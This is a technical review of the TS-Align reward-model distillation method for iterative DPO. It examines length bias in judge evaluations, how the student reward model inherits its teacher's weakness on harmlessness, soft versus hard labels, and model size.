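Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. Later versions of AlpacaEval therefore include a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Zhang and colleagues do not report length-controlled results, and some of their sample answers suggest that length is a concern.

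Untuned Alpaca's answer to one prompt about the best universities for studying robotics lists six in 30 words. The answer grows to 64 words after round 1 and 119 after round 2, but each version still lists six universities. Most of the added text is general remarks about research labs, industry partners and job prospects.

Another prompt asks for a catchy tweet that includes the company name "grid" at least five times. The untuned model and the round 1 model each use the name twice. The round 2 model uses it ten times, but it writes five tweets instead of the one requested, which makes its answer much longer.

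A few examples can't establish how much length affected the averages. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* gives a better idea of the likely size of the effect, though it used a different model and labeller. In the second of two on-policy rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers grew by 23%. Its win rate rose by 16.1 points and its length-controlled win rate by 10.5, so controlling for length removed about a third of the gain.

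Answer length could also distort the comparison between methods. If UltraRM rewards long answers more than the student does, teacher-only would produce longer answers, and part of its lead could come from their length. The lead could understate the teacher's benefit if the student favors long answers more. Average answer lengths for the three methods would help show whether length affected the comparison.

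### Would more prompts or answers help?

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of prompts in a single round of teacher-only DPO. Win rates generally rose from 6,000 prompts to 30,000, but the differences between 18,000 and 30,000 were not significant on most test sets. They concluded that 30,000 was a reasonable choice.

The result also suggests that using only the teacher on fewer prompts would be a simpler way to save time. At its measured speed, UltraRM could score 16 answers to each of 18,000 prompts in about 5.5 hours, compared with 6.9 hours of labelling for TS-Align at full size. This would also cut answer generation by 40% and remove the need to train a student. If the win rate stayed close to that of the full teacher-only run, it would probably beat TS-Align's too. The test covers only one round, so the extra prompts might matter more later, but a smaller teacher-only run is a serious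 alternative that the main comparison leaves out.

The test of larger answer pools covered 2 to 16 answers per prompt, and win rates improved notably between 8 and 16 on most sets. The paper doesn't compare the two-answer run with TS-Align, although both need the same number of teacher scores.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pool of answers for each prompt should ideally hold more than 100, which wouldn't increase the teacher's workload in TS-Align. But in later experiments with 5 to 200 answers per prompt, pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest stopped helping or made results worse as the number of answers grew. Choosing a rejected answer that scored about two standard deviations below the mean worked better.

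If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 16 answers is on average 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, which is close to that target. The lowest of 100 is about 2.5 below, and the lowest of 200 about 2.7. TS-Align's pairing rule is therefore reasonable at the size tested, but with hundreds of answers, the way the student chooses the rejected one would probably need to change.

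## What does the student learn from the teacher, and where does distillation fail?

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues retrained the student twice, from $S_0$ to $S_1$ and then to $S_2$. To measure what it had learned, they ran each version on pairs of answers that people had already compared and counted how often it gave the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

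| Test set | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful Base | 56.63% | 61.43% | 64.57% | 71.79% |
| Helpful Online | 50.48% | 53.57% | 57.89% | 62.20% |
| Helpful Rejection | 56.71% | 61.73% | 63.44% | 67.08% |
| SHP | 50.70% | 55.87% | 57.19% | 71.57% |
| AlpacaFarm | 59.40% | 61.48% | 62.29% | 61.65% |
| **Average of these five** | 54.78% | 58.82% | 61.08% | 66.86% |
| BeaverTails | 64.32% | 65.56% | 65.83% | 64.05% |
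| Harmless Base | 57.10% | 54.89% | 48.62% | 39.40% |

The student picked up the teacher's main weakness to about the same degree as its strengths. On the five helpfulness sets, the student's average accuracy rose by 6.3 points, which closed 52% of its initial gap to the teacher. On Harmless Base, where annotators chose the less harmful answer, its accuracy fell by 8.5 points, 48% of the way down to the teacher's below-chance accuracy.

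The average over all seven sets rises from 56.48% for $S_0$ to 59.98% for $S_2$, which obscures the drop on Harmless Base. The paper reports an average of 59.97% for $S_1$, which would mean that the second update added almost nothing, but the seven scores in that row average 59.22%. The second update therefore raised the average by 0.76 points, with a gain of 2.3 points on the helpfulness sets outweighing a drop of 6.3 on Harmless Base.

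By the end of training, the student scored higher than the teacher on BeaverTails and AlpacaFarm. It had scored higher on BeaverTails from the start, probably because its original training data included BeaverTails pairs and the teacher's didn't. Neither final difference exceeds 1.5 standard errors, but a student that also learns from other data could outperform its teacher.

Zhang and colleagues didn't retrain a student without the teacher's labels as a control. Each update also trains on the original 40,000 pairs again, so some of the gain in helpfulness may come from that repetition. The repetition can't easily explain the fall on Harmless Base, since the original pairs include human preferences for harmless answers.

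In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues compared the student's scores directly with the teacher's. They used about 480,000 answers from an untuned policy model, and as many again from the same model after one and two rounds of teacher-only training. The correlation between the scores rose from $S_0$ to $S_1$ to $S_2$ on every batch. This held for Mistral-7B as well as Alpaca-7B, although the student had trained only on Alpaca's answers, so what it learned wasn't specific to one model's writing.

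A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better choices. If both reward models score answers to easy prompts above answers to hard ones, their scores will correlate even if they disagree about which answer to a given prompt is best. Selecting pairs depends on the correlation within each prompt, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they calculated it that way.

### Why did the student get worse at judging harmlessness?

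The cause lies in the teacher's training. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained UltraRM on GPT-4's ratings of answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and on human preferences from SHP, OpenAI's summarization data and the "Helpful" part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The TS-Align paper lists all of HH-RLHF among UltraRM's sources, but UltraRM wasn't trained on the harmlessness pairs.

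UltraRM's 39.4% accuracy means that it scored the answer annotators considered more harmful higher about 61% of the time. If it only lacked relevant training data, its accuracy might be about 50%, the same as guessing. It probably did worse because the safer answer to a harmful request is often a refusal, and an RM that rewards helpfulness gives refusals low scores.

TS-Align passes this preference to the student through the teacher's corrections. Each round draws 10,000 of its 30,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, both of which contain harmful requests. If the student ranks a refusal first and a compliant answer last, and the teacher reverses them, retraining pushes the student strongly towards preferring the compliant answer. The corrections are therefore strongest where the student had learned from human data to prefer refusals and the teacher had not.

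The adapters that Zhang and colleagues added to prevent forgetting couldn't solve this, because the teacher's new labels contradict the old human labels. And because the adapters are averaged into one set of weights, the student can't follow the human labels on harmful requests and the teacher's labels on everything else.

The damage is barely visible in the Alpaca experiment. $S_2$ never labelled any of the experiment's data, and TS-Align's final win rate on Harmless Base was about the same as student-only's. But these win rates are measured against untuned Alpaca, which is a weak test of safety. In one BeaverTails example, a user asks for the most racist thing to shout on a street corner. Untuned Alpaca gives a slur, the round 1 model gives a list of slurs, and the round 2 model gives several with advice not to use them. The round 2 answer might well be preferred to Alpaca's, even though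 it is still unsafe.

The human evaluation was also unlikely to reveal the problem. It used only AlpacaEval and IFEval prompts, and annotators were instructed to prefer a helpful answer with some risk over a harmless but unhelpful one.

One possible remedy is to use more than one teacher. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied RMs that write a critique before giving a verdict. Training a 7-billion-parameter model only on mathematics lowered its accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%, and training it only on code lowered it to 68.0%, so this kind of interference isn't confined to RMs as small as TS-Align's student. Su, Pan and colleagues trained separate teachers for safety, mathematics and code, then had the matching teacher supervise each of the student's critiques. Across eight benchmarks, the resulting RM scored about 5% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on all three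 subjects together.

The equivalent for TS-Align would be to send harmful requests to a safety reward model. Someone would still have to decide how to recognise those requests and when a refusal is better than a helpful answer. Zhang and colleagues place the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness outside their paper's scope.

### Can the student train a different policy model?

Zhang and colleagues next used the student to train Mistral-7B-SFT-Beta, a stronger model than Alpaca. They ran one round of DPO with the initial student's labels and a separate round with the final student's. GPT-4 Turbo compared the two resulting models with the untuned Mistral model.

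| Test set | Initial student | Final student | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful Base | 78.76% | 79.90% | +1.14 |
| Helpful Online | 72.15% | 73.61% | +1.46 |
| Helpful Rejection | 77.00% | 80.04% | +3.04 |
| AlpacaEval | 72.82% | 76.21% | +3.39 |
| IFEval | 56.95% | 61.26% | +4.31 |
| BeaverTails | 63.87% | 61.23% | −2.64 |
| Harmless Base | 65.87% | 60.42% | −5.45 |
| **Average** | 69.63% | 70.38% | +0.75 |

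The average gain of 0.75 points is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. But the final student gained 2.7 points on the five helpfulness and instruction-following sets and lost 4.0 on the two safety sets, and both changes exceed three standard errors. The average is positive only because five of the seven sets don't focus on safety. If helpfulness and safety had equal weight, the final student would score 0.7 points lower than the initial one.

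The final student's policy also came close to Zephyr-7B-Beta, which averaged 70.61%. Zephyr starts from the same Mistral model and was trained on 64,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to what the student learned from the teacher. But the initial student's policy was already within a point of Zephyr, and that student had not been trained on any of the teacher's labels. Most of the result must therefore come from something else, such as training on Mistral's own answers. Both students' policies also beat SPIN, which uses no external RM and averaged 67.10% after two rounds.

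The test doesn't show how close the student comes to replacing its teacher. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral on the teacher's labels to produce answers for the correlation test, but they don't report win rates for those models.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better-trained policy either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that even a perfectly accurate RM can train a policy very slowly if it gives the policy's likely answers nearly equal scores. The proof concerns policy-gradient reinforcement learning, not DPO.

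### What do hard labels leave out?

Because TS-Align keeps only the order of each pair, the student can't tell a narrow win from a decisive one.

More labels wouldn't directly show the student how far apart the teacher scored two answers, because TS-Align always labels the higher-scoring answer as better. If it instead sampled each label according to the teacher's probabilities, an answer with a 60% chance of being better would lose 40% of the time, and the student could learn from many such pairs that the answers were close. The missing information may not matter much for selecting pairs, because the student only has to find the best and worst of 16 answers. But the size of each gap could still help it learn the right order from fewer examples.

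The most direct evidence comes from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*. They trained an RM with 3 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the teacher. With bare verdicts it scored 70.3% on RewardBench, and with their full method it scored 79.5%, close to GPT-4o's own 82.4%. Part of the method trains the student to reproduce the difference between the teacher's scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=\Big(\big(s^+-s^-\big)-\big(t^+-t^-\big)\Big)^2$$

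Here $s$ and $t$ are the student's and teacher's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. If the teacher scores them 8 and 7, the student should score the preferred answer one point higher than the rejected one. A gap of three points would be as wrong as a gap of −1.

However, the full method also has the teacher rewrite rejected answers into slightly better ones and trains the student to keep predicting text as well as scoring it. A simpler method that added a margin to the usual loss scored just 70.4%. With a different teacher, the margin raised accuracy from 71.8% to 72.8%, compared with 80.2% for the full method. Score differences alone may therefore add little, at least in that form. They would be easy to try in TS-Align because the teacher already produces both scores.

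Two other studies compare hard and soft labels for training a policy model, so they apply to the student only by analogy. Zhang, Zhou and Cai used a large RM in place of human judgement and randomly reversed some of its labels to simulate errors. They trained a separate preference model on those labels, then used it to label the pairs for iterative DPO. Their own offline method, DP3O, used that model's probabilities as soft labels alongside the original hard ones. The table averages win rates against the untuned model's answers and against the preferred answers in the dataset.

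| Training method | No labels reversed | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, hard labels only | 63.26% | 49.13% | 37.62% |
| DP3O, with soft labels | 67.95% | 59.60% | 39.89% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.24% | 40.85% | 19.34% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.84% | 44.15% | 12.80% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.69% | 54.40% | 11.33% |

Iterative DPO improved each round with clean labels and ultimately outperformed both offline methods. With 45% of labels reversed, it got worse each round and finally beat the untuned model in only 17% of comparisons. Repeated training seems to amplify both what the preference model has learned correctly and its mistakes.

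TS-Align's student learns from labels that contain many errors. UltraRM, the teacher, disagrees with annotators on about a third of the helpfulness pairs and 61% of the Harmless Base pairs. These percentages don't directly measure the error rate of the student's labels, because UltraRM's errors aren't random and annotators make mistakes too. But a consistent bias towards harmful answers may be harder to average out than random noise.

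Soft labels helped at every noise level. Two methods that softened all labels by a fixed amount did worse than ordinary DPO when the labels were clean, so the benefit seems to come from knowing which pairs are uncertain. Zhang, Zhou and Cai also show that soft labels make training less noisy but introduce the errors of the model that supplies the probabilities, so the benefit depends on that model.

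*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also gives a theoretical argument for using score differences. In its analysis, the error of a policy that learns from score differences shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs per round. With sampled preferences, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Cutting the error tenfold would take ten times as many pairs with score differences and a hundred times as many with sampled preferences.

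The faster rate requires a policy model that can represent the rewards exactly, and any error in the reward model remains however many pairs are used. In practice, soft labels did slightly worse than ordinary on-policy DPO, with length-controlled win rates of 44.0% and 45.4% on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. TS-Align's labels also aren't sampled, so it may gain less from soft labels than the theory predicts.

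### Is the student too small?

The student's size doesn't explain its failure on harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues also tested an OpenAssistant reward model with 304 million parameters, fewer than the student has, and it beat the final student on both Harmless Base (64.1%) and Helpful Base (68.4%). It was trained on a larger and more varied set of human preferences, including HH-RLHF. A small encoder can evidently learn to judge both harmlessness and helpfulness if its training labels cover both.

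Model size may matter more on SHP, whose prompts are much longer on average than those in the other sets. The small OpenAssistant model scored 53.8% there and the final student 57.2%, although both had trained on SHP pairs. A 6.9-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model, trained on a similar mix of data, scored 68.6%.

*Tiny Reward Models* suggests that small reward models have more trouble covering several domains than specializing in one. Its 400-million-parameter encoders averaged 86.4% on RewardBench when separate models handled chat, reasoning and safety. A single model of the same size, trained on all three, scored 75.6%, lower than the 78.4% from specialists with only 150 million parameters. Averaging the specialists' weights didn't produce a good general model. TS-Align's averaged adapters may have the same problem, although they share an encoder that trains on all the data.

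These models take both answers as input together, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of RMs that score each answer separately. This format would also make TS-Align slower, because finding the best and worst of 16 answers takes at least 22 comparisons of two answers each, instead of 16 separate scores.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a cleaner test of size, because all its RMs trained on the same 26 million preference pairs. On one benchmark, accuracy in the Qwen3 series rose steadily from 68.8% with 0.6 billion parameters to 76.2% with 8 billion. But on another, the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion-parameter model, 72.9% to 69.5%. The base model mattered too. On the first benchmark, an RM built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.5%, 6.3 points more than the Qwen3 model of the same size.

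A larger student would probably be more accurate, but it would also be slower, and with UltraRM as the teacher, the student already saves little labelling time.
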